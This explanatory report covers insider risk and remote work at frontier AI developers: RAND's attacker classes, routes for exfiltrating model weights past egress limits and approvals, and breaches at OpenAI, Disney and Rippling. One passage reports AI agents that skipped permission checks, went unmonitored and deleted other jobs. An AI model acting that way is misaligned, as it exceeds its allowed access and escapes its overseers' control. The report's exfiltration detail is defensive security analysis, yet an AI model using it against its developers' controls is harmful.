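# Remote work, commercial collaboration software and insider risk at frontier AI developers

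## What AI developers need to protect, and from whom

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A rival company or a foreign government might want to steal their finished models or the research knowledge used to build them. Insider risk is the risk that someone with authorised access, such as an employee, a contractor or a supplier's technician, misuses that access or lets an outsider use it. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation.

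Staff at these companies work from several offices and from home, and much of their discussion, writing and code is kept in software that other companies run. Both practices enlarge the attack surface, meaning all the points at which someone could try to get into a system or take data out. But they are separate problems, since a company could call everyone back to the office and still keep its research in Slack, the workplace chat service. Giving up Slack would not prevent an employee from memorising a technique and taking it to a competitor.

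Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how thieves might copy a finished model and what it would take to stop them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to research knowledge.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

A trained model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which the training process adjusts until the model performs well. The weights of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are estimated to take up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes). Training it reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief would need only two other things. The first is computing power to run the model, which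 costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second is the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. Both models are now several generations old, but weights need guarding because training a model costs so much more than running a stolen one. A stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

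Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. One example, which has long been public, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagined a thief who obtained this method before it was published. The thief would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more usable. The term "algorithmic insights" excludes raw datasets, model weights and methods that everyone already knows.

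Knowledge of better methods is valuable because it saves computing power. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to three. The computing power that developers put into frontier training also grew roughly fivefold a year, so the combined effect was about fifteenfold. A competitor short of chips could therefore make up part of the difference with better methods. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models came close to leading American ones with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The budget comparison is shaky because DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The case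 shows how useful good methods can be, but it is not evidence of theft. A stolen method is of little direct use to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could still sell it.

Model weights are stored on servers as one large file, or a few copies of it. Most people who use a model never need to read the whole file, so a developer can keep the copies on a small number of machines and monitor them closely. The file's size also makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice. RAND chose weights for its 2024 study partly because they are easier to defend than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise and take away.

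An insight such as a recipe for training a model exists at once as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in the heads of the people who developed it, and a thief needs only one of these. There are also copies on laptops, in email attachments and chat logs, in drafts of conference talks and on whiteboards. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and its size offers some protection, but a useful tuning trick may fit into a few sentences. An insight's value does not seem to depend on its size. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough that participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

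The two assets are not entirely separate. Someone with the weights can work out some of the methods that produced them, and outsiders can sometimes infer a method from how a released model behaves. Insights also lose value as others discover them, some within weeks and some after years, so the harm from a leak depends a good deal on when it happens.

### Distributed work, collaboration software and insiders

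"Distributed work" covers at least four arrangements that expose different things. A developer with offices in two cities can put guards and locked doors in both, but colleagues in different offices use messages and video calls instead of talking across a desk, which may leave a record on somebody's server. Employees who work from home use their laptops outside any building the company controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that people who work apart lose an informal check on fraud, the habit of asking a colleague whether a strange email really came from them. Employees who travel take their laptops through hotels and airports, where officials in some countries examine devices under the pretext of security inspections. Outside contractors may work in the developer's own office, but a different firm may employ them and own their computers.

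Collaboration software means chat, document, video-meeting and code-hosting services, such as Slack, Google Docs, Notion and GitHub, usually run by an outside company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list Slack, GitHub and Notion among the vendors that process material containing insights. That makes these vendors possible targets of a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a company by first compromising its supplier. A developer with its whole staff in one building would probably still use such services, so the risks are not specific to remote work, but remote staff tend to have more of their conversations on these services.

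Insiders differ mainly in what they intend. A malicious insider takes material on purpose, for money, for a cause, out of resentment or to start a competing business. Some plan to do so before they are hired, including people whom intelligence services have trained to become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. A careless insider intends no harm but says too much in a conference talk or leaves a password where others can find it. Someone else controls a compromised insider, through either a stolen account or threats. An employee whose account is stolen may know nothing about it, and the thief's activity will look like the employee's ordinary work in the company's records.

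All three can hold valid credentials. For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define theft as the unauthorised transfer of an insight rather than as an unauthorised login. An employee who is allowed to read a document still acts without authorisation by passing it to someone who is not. Former employees are harder to categorise. The company can cancel their accounts, but they still remember what they learned and may not realise which parts of it are secret.

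### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level for model weights (SL1 to SL5, introduced in 2024) and an insight security level for algorithmic insights (ISL1 to ISL5, introduced in 2026).

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | Levels meant to stop them |
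|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and skilled hackers attacking at random | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1, ISL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2, ISL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3, ISL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4, ISL4 |
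| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5, ISL5 |

RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates in the third row, even though a disgruntled researcher has access rather than ten accomplices or a million dollars. It did so because a robust defence against either threat takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. The placement suits an employee who acts alone, but someone whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or planted can draw on that service's money and expertise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss planted operatives under ISL4.

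SL2 therefore gives no assurance of protection against a company's own staff. RAND says so directly, and calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND is also more cautious about the protection offered at the top of the scale. Systems at levels one to four can "likely thwart" the attackers concerned, or most of them, while a level five system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the highest-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from attackers of that class, and that developing the missing measures might take around five years.

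The insight levels are cumulative and assume that the developer has already protected the underlying models to an appropriate level. A developer may still aim higher for one asset than for the other. For instance, it might choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. Requirements range from ordinary good practice at ISL1 to a ban at ISL5 on working with insights remotely. RAND lets each developer decide which insights need which level.

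State espionage is a current concern for these companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relayed reports that OpenAI had been hiring from the CIA. Constantin also cited the chief executive of Strider, who believes states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells intelligence about such espionage.

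### What RAND's experts can and cannot establish

Both studies rest on expert judgement. For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats. It compiled 38 attack routes, most with evidence of use against a real target. The experts then rated, from one to five, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each route against an average technology company. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the published scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average.

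The 2026 study had 20 participants. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten sent in their answers separately; the researchers also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. Security engineers and security managers made up the largest groups. Three participants were specialists in human intelligence, the craft of getting secrets out of people, and one was an AI researcher. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the results in July 2026, with a list of 44 attack routes. Of these, 38 come from the earlier framework, some of them reworked, and six are new:

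- former employees who carry knowledge away
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation
- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen in person
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hidden recording devices inside it
- tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

Five of the six work through what people say, show or remember.

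Ratings like these are good evidence of what experienced practitioners consider possible and where they agree, but weak evidence of how often attacks happen. In the 2026 study, each participant answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers into a five-point score. A high score may therefore mean only that nearly everyone said yes, not that the attack is common or likely to succeed. The researchers refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers another subject, so readers cannot see how the panel divided on a given route. Professional background also influenced the answers. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and similar physical measures were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential.

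Many of the national security experts RAND consulted in 2024 said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so counting publicly known cases would not settle the matter either.

Two of the 2026 findings directly concern remote work and insiders. The first is that distributed work brings distinctive weaknesses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name shoulder surfing, access to devices away from the office, and the removal of devices and storage media, and they connect these with homes, shared workspaces, conferences and travel. They did not compare developers that allow remote work with developers that forbid it, so they did not measure how much risk each weakness adds. Shoulder surfing and the removal of devices can also happen in an ordinary office. An employee can walk out with a hard drive, and the researchers cite a 2016 experiment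 at 46 companies in which hired testers captured sensitive information by sight in 91 percent of attempts.

Participants worried most about human sources. Much of this concern was about careless staff who reveal information in casual conversation, in conference presentations or at social events, where technical controls do little to help. The panel included three human-intelligence specialists, which might have inclined it towards this view, but the experts in the 2024 study also broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, though their estimates for particular human routes varied widely.

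Conversations can also leak from a company's own offices, without any remote work or commercial software. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Several former employees were not surprised, and five people familiar with the matter said some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

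## How model weights could leave through an employee's access

To steal a model's weights, a thief has to reach the servers that store them and then get a very large file out before anyone intervenes. An employee's account could help with both, whether the thief is the employee or an outsider who has taken over the employee's laptop or account.

Developers disclose little about their network layouts, but the usual route has the same main stages. It runs from the employee's laptop through sign-in and an access gateway to the research cluster, the linked computers on which staff train and test models. It then continues to the storage that holds the weights and out to the internet. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) cover defences along this route. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's standard, separate from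 RAND's SL3. Anthropic adopted it in May 2025 with the release of its model Claude Opus 4, and added more than 100 security controls to meet it.

### From the laptop to the research cluster

If a developer keeps weights only on servers, a stolen or infected laptop contains no model to copy. It may still contain code and documents, and anyone who controls it while the employee is signed in can do whatever the employee can do. Anthropic expects attackers to try infected files, phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) and laptop theft. One of its defences is allowlisting, which lets a laptop run only programs the company has approved. Anthropic says that this, together with software that looks for signs of an attack, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A skilled intruder may still be able to misuse an approved program such as a web browser. A laptop is probably easier to steal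 from a home than from a guarded office, but an infected file works equally well in either place.

A thief who has only the employee's password should fail at sign-in, because Anthropic's staff also need a hardware security key, a small device that answers a challenge from the website. The answer is valid only for the real site's address, so a fake login page collects nothing reusable. Systems containing weights also accept sign-ins only from laptops that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved. These measures work the same way at home and in the office. They do less against a thief who steals an access token after the employee has signed in, or who controls the approved laptop. To limit the damage, Anthropic requires users of privileged cloud accounts to sign in again every hour.

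The access gateway is a checkpoint between the public internet and the company's internal systems. It can check who is making a request, on which device and from where. Working from home matters most at this stage. Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources that come from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. This is meant to stop a thief from using a stolen token on their own computer. A developer could approve only its office networks, which would shut out everyone at home. It could also let home workers connect through the gateway and treat the gateway as the approved location, but malware on an employee's laptop could then use the same connection. Anthropic does not specify in its list of controls which arrangement it uses.

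Once inside the research cluster, a thief can do what the employee's role allows. A typical researcher might be able to start experiments, read code and send prompts to unreleased models. None of this requires permission to read the weights, because the servers running a model can return its answers without giving out the file. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that document on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an incident in which people used models without accessing any weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a software flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key let them use several models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

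Some programs on the cluster, such as those that continue a model's training, do have to load the weights themselves. A thief could try to alter one of these programs instead of asking for the file directly. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code. It also divides its network into segments so that an intruder in a less sensitive part cannot easily move to a more sensitive one.

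Employees now share their access with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started more agents that skipped permission checks because of outdated instructions, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic noticed only because of the deletion, since its monitoring of AI use did not cover these agents. The account does not mention access to weights. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but in August its monitoring still did not cover all AI use on sensitive clusters.

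Working from home makes little difference at this stage. Research clusters are normally in data centres, so an engineer at the company's headquarters also uses them remotely.

### Storage, and approval by a second person

Besides keeping the weights on a few closely monitored machines, a developer can reduce the number of people authorised to access them, as RAND recommended in 2024. A thief could take over any authorised account. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a one in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised that year is then about 63 percent with 1,000 accounts and about 5 percent with 50. A developer might therefore restrict access even if it trusts all of its staff.

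Anthropic adds approval by a second person, which it calls two-party control. An employee who needs access to weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get that person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. A thief with one stolen account therefore has to deceive or recruit someone else, and the request leaves a record. The protection depends on the second person's attention, and someone who approves several similar requests a day may stop reading the reasons. An employee with a legitimate need for the weights can also misuse the access after a proper approval. Anthropic accordingly leaves threats from insiders who have or can request such access outside the scope of its ASL-3 protections.

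Remote work may weaken the approval check slightly, because a remote approver can't ask a colleague in person about an odd request and may have only a message from an account that a thief controls. A phone or video call would restore part of the check.

A thief who gains access to the stored weights could have the storage service copy them directly to a cloud account the thief controls, which would usually be quicker than downloading them to a laptop. Anthropic uses its cloud providers' policy tools to prevent weights from being copied outside its security perimeter.

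Encryption protects a stored file, but a server has to decrypt the weights in order to run the model. At that point an administrator of the server, or malware with the same privileges, could read them from memory. Confidential computing is a way of keeping data encrypted while in use, so that only a protected area of the chip can read it. It works roughly as follows:

1. The chip loads the program that will run the model into the protected area.
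2. It produces a signed statement identifying exactly which program it has loaded.
3. A separate server checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the developer has approved that program.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area, where the rest of the server cannot read them.

Confidential computing should prevent even an administrator with full control of the server from copying the weights. But it relies on the chip having no exploitable flaw, and it doesn't help if someone can make the approved program output the weights. RAND recommended confidential computing in 2024. It is not among the ten controls that Anthropic listed in February 2026, though Anthropic describes these only as its notable controls.

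Staff at a developer's cloud partners also work close to the weights. Anthropic, for example, also offers its main models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It requires such partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against their own insiders. Even if a developer called all its employees back to the office, it would still depend on how well its cloud partners supervise their own staff.

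### File size and limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It works well for weights because they are so large. Consider a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in two bytes. The file is 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, sending it takes about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight, before anyone arrived for work. With a limit of 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, the same transfer takes about 185 days.

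A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the file. Quantisation, a common technique for making models cheaper to run, rounds each parameter from 16 bits (two bytes) to fewer. This usually reduces the model's quality, slightly at 8 bits and more noticeably at very low bit counts, but the thief may accept that loss.

| Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
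|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 4 | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 46 days |
| 2 | 250 GB | 33 minutes | 23 days |

Compression also weakens other defences, such as limits on session length. Anthropic's privileged accounts have to sign in again after one hour. In that time, a connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry 450 gigabytes (GB), which is less than a quarter of the original file but 90 percent of the 4-bit version.

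A 10-kilobyte research note is 200 million times smaller than the 2 TB file. Even at 1 megabit per second, its 80,000 bits would leave in less than a tenth of a second. To make the transfer last a day, the developer would have to reduce the limit to about one bit per second, which is too slow for email. Egress limits therefore protect weights and large datasets but do almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights.

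Caps on outbound data also have to leave room for the developer's ordinary business. If a service sends its customers a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, it needs 32 megabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would get the 4-bit file out in about a day and a half. A developer can make this harder by allowing only model answers through that channel and monitoring it for anything else. The cap also has to apply to the whole network, because a thief could get around per-connection caps by opening many connections.

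Anthropic called its egress controls preliminary and experimental in 2025. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. Setting limits had an early benefit, because it forced the company to find out what data was leaving its networks and why. In February 2026, Anthropic said the controls make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It has not published the limits, so outsiders cannot do the calculation above for a real Claude model.

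An employee's home connection seldom limits how fast weights can be stolen. Uploading 2 TB from a house at 20 megabits per second would take about nine days, but a thief with enough access would send the file directly from a server in the data centre. Physical theft is harder for someone at home. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket and isn't subject to network limits, but someone has to be in the building to connect it to a server. Data-centre technicians are therefore a concern, because they have to work on site.

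### How far the published controls go

Anthropic's most recent *Risk Report* came out in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, its appendix on weight security lists the same ten controls as the February edition. These are the measures described above and centralised monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. In February it marked a redaction on only one, the approval by a second person. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses since then, or it may only have become more careful about describing them in public.

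The list shows that Anthropic has thought about every stage of the route, but it is weak evidence of how well the controls work. Anthropic wrote it, and the published versions omit how many people can reach the weights and how often approvers refuse requests. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that its controls still had exceptions and workarounds, which it was working to reduce. It has hired outside auditors and testers who simulate attacks, but has not published their detailed findings.

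Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies, and does not claim that they would stop a state that targeted it with new methods of attack. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added in the August edition that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. It also expects the problem to get harder, because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies, and because attackers, helped by more capable models, are improving faster than defenders.

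A stronger option is to keep the weights on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that this might eventually be necessary. In its May 2026 public safety roadmap, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was using it for work to measure how much productivity was lost. It had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It planned to start running some models in isolated environments "in the near future" and aimed to harden its internal systems more broadly by July 2027.

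The same roadmap includes a prototype that checks whether outgoing text came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic says it wants to ensure that nobody has tampered with its models' output. Such a check might also catch pieces of the weights that a thief had disguised as ordinary answers, which an egress limit alone would let through.

### Known leaks, and the search for a confirmed theft

Two well-known leaks of weights began with people or firms the developer had given access to. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. The source was apparently someone with approved access. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model was about 130 GB, which takes about 17 minutes to send at 1 gigabit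 per second. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran a 4-bit version of the smallest model on a laptop.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. He said that an overenthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a file's source.

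Meta and Mistral had given the files to the recipients, so neither leak required a break-in. Egress limits and second approvers inside the companies' networks could not have stopped the recipients from passing the files on. There is no sign that remote work played a part in either leak. The two cases provide little evidence about how hard it would be to take weights that a developer has never distributed.

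As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because the best-resourced state attacks seldom become public and a thief could run a stolen model privately for years.

Some reports that sound like thefts of weights describe leaked documents or copied capabilities instead. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) covers a leak of documents describing Anthropic's Mythos model. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese AI companies of copying capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). The companies allegedly used distillation, which means collecting a model's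 answers and training another model on them. This requires only customer access, and the weights never leave the developer's servers.

According to ai.rud.is, however, Anthropic argues in the August report that stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

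## Research written down in chat and shared documents

The approvals and egress limits that protect model weights do little to protect a chat message explaining why a training run failed. Any colleague with access to the conversation can read the message, and it is short enough to copy by hand. The amount of research a developer exposes this way depends on how much its staff write down, how many people can read it and how long the software keeps it.

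Distributed work could add to the exposure because people who do not share an office type what they would otherwise have said aloud. They often type it in channels (group chats in a service such as Slack) that most of the company can open. The service keeps the messages for years, and anyone with access to a single account can search them. Channel access, retention and search do not depend on where people work.

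### Remote work and the shift to writing

Longqi Yang and colleagues tested the first step by studying more than 61,000 Microsoft employees in the United States, and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021. Before the pandemic, researchers could seldom measure the effects of remote work because only certain kinds of employee were allowed to do it, but in early 2020 Microsoft sent almost everyone home.

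The researchers had to separate the effect of remote work from other changes that spring, such as school closures. *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021), from the University of California, Berkeley, explains that 18 percent of Microsoft's employees already worked remotely before the pandemic. They lived through the pandemic too, but their place of work stayed the same. The researchers matched employees with similar roles, seniority and length of service, and compared how the habits of the two groups changed. In a hypothetical case where messages rose by 30 percent among newly remote employees and by 10 percent among those already remote, the researchers would attribute 10 percentage points of the increase to the pandemic and the other 20 to remote work.

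The study summarized in Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?* found that remote work moved communication from calls and meetings to email and instant messages. Remote work reduced time in meetings by about 5 percent, even though many employees had more meetings during the pandemic. The volume of emails and instant messages went up, according to the publisher's summary. Colleagues' locations mattered as well as the employee's own, so someone who goes to the office every day may still write more if the rest of the team is elsewhere.

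This is good evidence that remote staff send more messages, but weaker evidence that they write down more secrets. The researchers' data had all message content removed, so they could not tell whether the extra messages contained technical ideas or arrangements for calls. The data cover one company from December 2019 to June 2020. Matching can't account for differences missing from personnel records, and people who worked remotely before 2020 may have had unusual habits.

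Remote work also cut the share of time that employees spent collaborating with other groups by about 25 percent, and they added new collaborators more slowly. This might help to contain a secret, because fewer people would hear about another team's ideas in conversation, but it helps little if the same people can look up the other team's channels.

### Channels, retention and search

A "public" channel in Slack is open to the members of a company's workspace, but not to guests or the wider internet. Whoever creates a channel decides whether to make it public or private. Salesforce, which owns Slack, recommends public channels as the "go-to for most work" in *Compare Channel Types in Slack*, saying that teams learn from each other in them.

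Members of a Slack workspace can find and join any public channel, and its messages and files appear in their search results, according to Slack's *What is a channel?*. Oregon State University's *Using Channels in Slack* says that a search covers every public channel in the workspace, including those the user has never joined. A member can also preview a channel, which is more discreet than joining because joining alerts the people already in it, according to the finance newsletter OnlyCFO.

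On paid plans, Slack keeps messages for the lifetime of the workspace by default. Free workspaces keep them for a year at most. A hypothetical developer with 1,000 employees who each post 50 messages in public channels on 250 days a year would produce 12.5 million messages a year. After five years, a new employee could search 62.5 million messages, many by people who have since left.

Companies benefit from keeping research in chat and shared documents because a new researcher can find out why a team abandoned an idea three years earlier and avoid repeating the experiment. An intruder with that researcher's account can find the same information without knowing beforehand who works on what. AI assistants that search company files make these searches easier for both.

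### The 2023 OpenAI breach

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its AI technologies. The New York Times revealed the theft in July 2024, relying on two anonymous people familiar with the incident. The Star republished the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

The details came from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, which shows that a thief can take research without access to the model weights. The published accounts do not identify the techniques that employees had discussed, the forum's software or how the hacker got in, so it is unclear whether remote work or a commercial service contributed.

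OpenAI's executives told the board about the theft, and told employees at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They thought the hacker was a private person who, as far as they knew, had no links to another country's government, so they did not see the theft as a national security threat. A spokesperson later told Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

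American laws on reporting data breaches mostly cover personal information, so a private company that loses only research may have no duty to announce it. Other developers could have lost discussions in the same way without outsiders finding out. OpenAI's view of the hacker is hard to assess because the company did not ask law enforcement to investigate. Even a private individual could have sold the material to a government afterwards.

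Some employees worried that China or another foreign adversary could steal OpenAI's technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to prevent this. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company accused him of leaking other information but that its real motive was political. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Its head of security, Matt Knight, said OpenAI had started investing in security years before it released ChatGPT.

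### One Disney employee's password

A 2024 theft from Disney shows more clearly how much a single account can yield, because the thief admitted the details in a plea agreement. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer*, Ryan Mitchell Kramer posted a program online that was supposed to generate AI art but contained a malicious file. A Disney employee downloaded it to a personal computer in April or May 2024, which gave Kramer access to the computer and to an online account where the employee stored personal and work passwords.

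Kramer used one of those passwords to get into the employee's Slack account, and in May he downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of confidential data from thousands of Disney's channels. In July he contacted the employee, posing as a member of a Russian hacktivist group, and threatened to publish the files. When the employee did not reply, he released them along with the employee's own bank and medical records. The leaked material included revenue figures and login details, and Disney reportedly shut down its Slack channels afterwards (Security Boulevard, *California Man Will Plead Guilty to Last Year's Disney Hack*, 2025).

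The download was more than half the size of the hypothetical 2-terabyte model used earlier to illustrate egress limits. At 1 gigabit per second, it would have taken about two and a half hours. An egress limit on Disney's own network could not have slowed it, because Slack stores its customers' messages on servers outside their networks. Customers have to rely on the vendor to notice or limit a bulk download.

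Prosecutors did not mention whether the employee worked from home. The breach was possible because Slack accepted login details taken from a personal computer. If Disney had allowed sign-ins only from managed devices (computers it configured and monitored itself), the password alone would not have been enough.

### Search logs and a decoy channel at Rippling

Kramer was an outsider who used an employee's account. Rippling, which sells payroll and human-resources software, sued its competitor Deel in March 2025, alleging that one of Rippling's own employees misused his account for Deel. Deel denies the claims.

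The employee was Keith O'Brien, a payroll compliance manager in Dublin. According to Rippling's *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy, Orchestrated Long-Running Trade-Secret Theft* (2025), he searched Slack more than 6,000 times over about four months. He allegedly searched for "Deel" an average of 23 times a day and learned which of Deel's customers were considering switching to Rippling and what prices Rippling planned to offer them. The Quota's *Tech HR company Rippling alleges competitor Deel sent mole* quotes the complaint's claim that from November 2024 he previewed channels "at a rate orders of magnitude greater than he had before". He allegedly viewed channels about competition with Deel more than 450 times, although they were unrelated to his payroll work.

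Rippling credits its security team with detecting the unusual activity. FindLaw's account gives a larger role to a reporter, who contacted the company in February 2025 after coming across some of its Slack messages. It says Rippling then looked for search terms that would have led to such messages and found that one employee had made many suspicious searches. If that is right, the evidence had been in the logs for months before anyone looked for it.

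Rippling then set a trap to find out whether Deel was involved:

1. It created an empty Slack channel called "d-defectors", which nobody had used or searched for.
2. It wrote a letter implying that the channel contained messages of interest to Deel.
3. It sent the letter only to Deel's chairman, Deel's head of US legal and an outside lawyer for the company.
4. It watched the logs. Within hours, it says, O'Brien searched for the channel.

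O'Brien's search for an unusual name that only three outsiders had received is strong evidence that the name reached him through one of them. It does not show which one, or prove by itself that he had sent anything in return.

*The alleged Deel spy just admitted to passing along company secrets* (Morse, 2025) describes an affidavit that O'Brien later gave to an Irish court. He wrote that Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, had mentioned James Bond and offered him money to spy on Rippling. He said he received $6,000 in November and monthly payments after that. He also claimed that Deel's lawyers had asked him to destroy his phone with an axe. The search records were on Slack's servers, so destroying the phone would not have removed them.

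Deel says O'Brien made the affidavit under "extreme duress" and that it is "replete with falsehoods", according to Claims Journal's *Deel Sues Rippling for Defamation, Escalates Silicon Valley Feud* (2025). Deel alleged in its counterclaims that Rippling had pressured O'Brien into telling a false story and that he was a whistleblower with concerns about Rippling's business practices. Rippling denies this.

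The case is ongoing. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that federal prosecutors had issued grand jury subpoenas about the alleged plot, according to PYMNTS's *Justice Department Investigates Allegations That Deel Recruited Spy at Rival Firm Rippling*. Deel said it was not aware of a criminal investigation. In February Judge Charles Breyer allowed Rippling's racketeering and trade secret claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026). At that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support the claims.

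*Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026) reports that Breyer refused in September to bar O'Brien's testimony. O'Brien had declined to answer more than 100 of Deel's questions and requests, partly by invoking his right not to incriminate himself. Breyer also sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration. None of these rulings decides whether the spying took place.

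O'Brien was working at Rippling's Dublin office on the day court-appointed solicitors confronted him there, and the allegations do not involve working from home. If the allegations are true, the spying was easy because O'Brien, a payroll manager in Ireland, could read the sales team's channels.

### Scale AI's public documents

A document shared by link can be even easier to reach than a chat channel. In Google Docs, the owner can give access to named people or to anyone who has the document's address. With the second setting, the address works like a shared password that anyone who has it can forward. Readers don't have to sign in, so the owner may never learn who has read the document.

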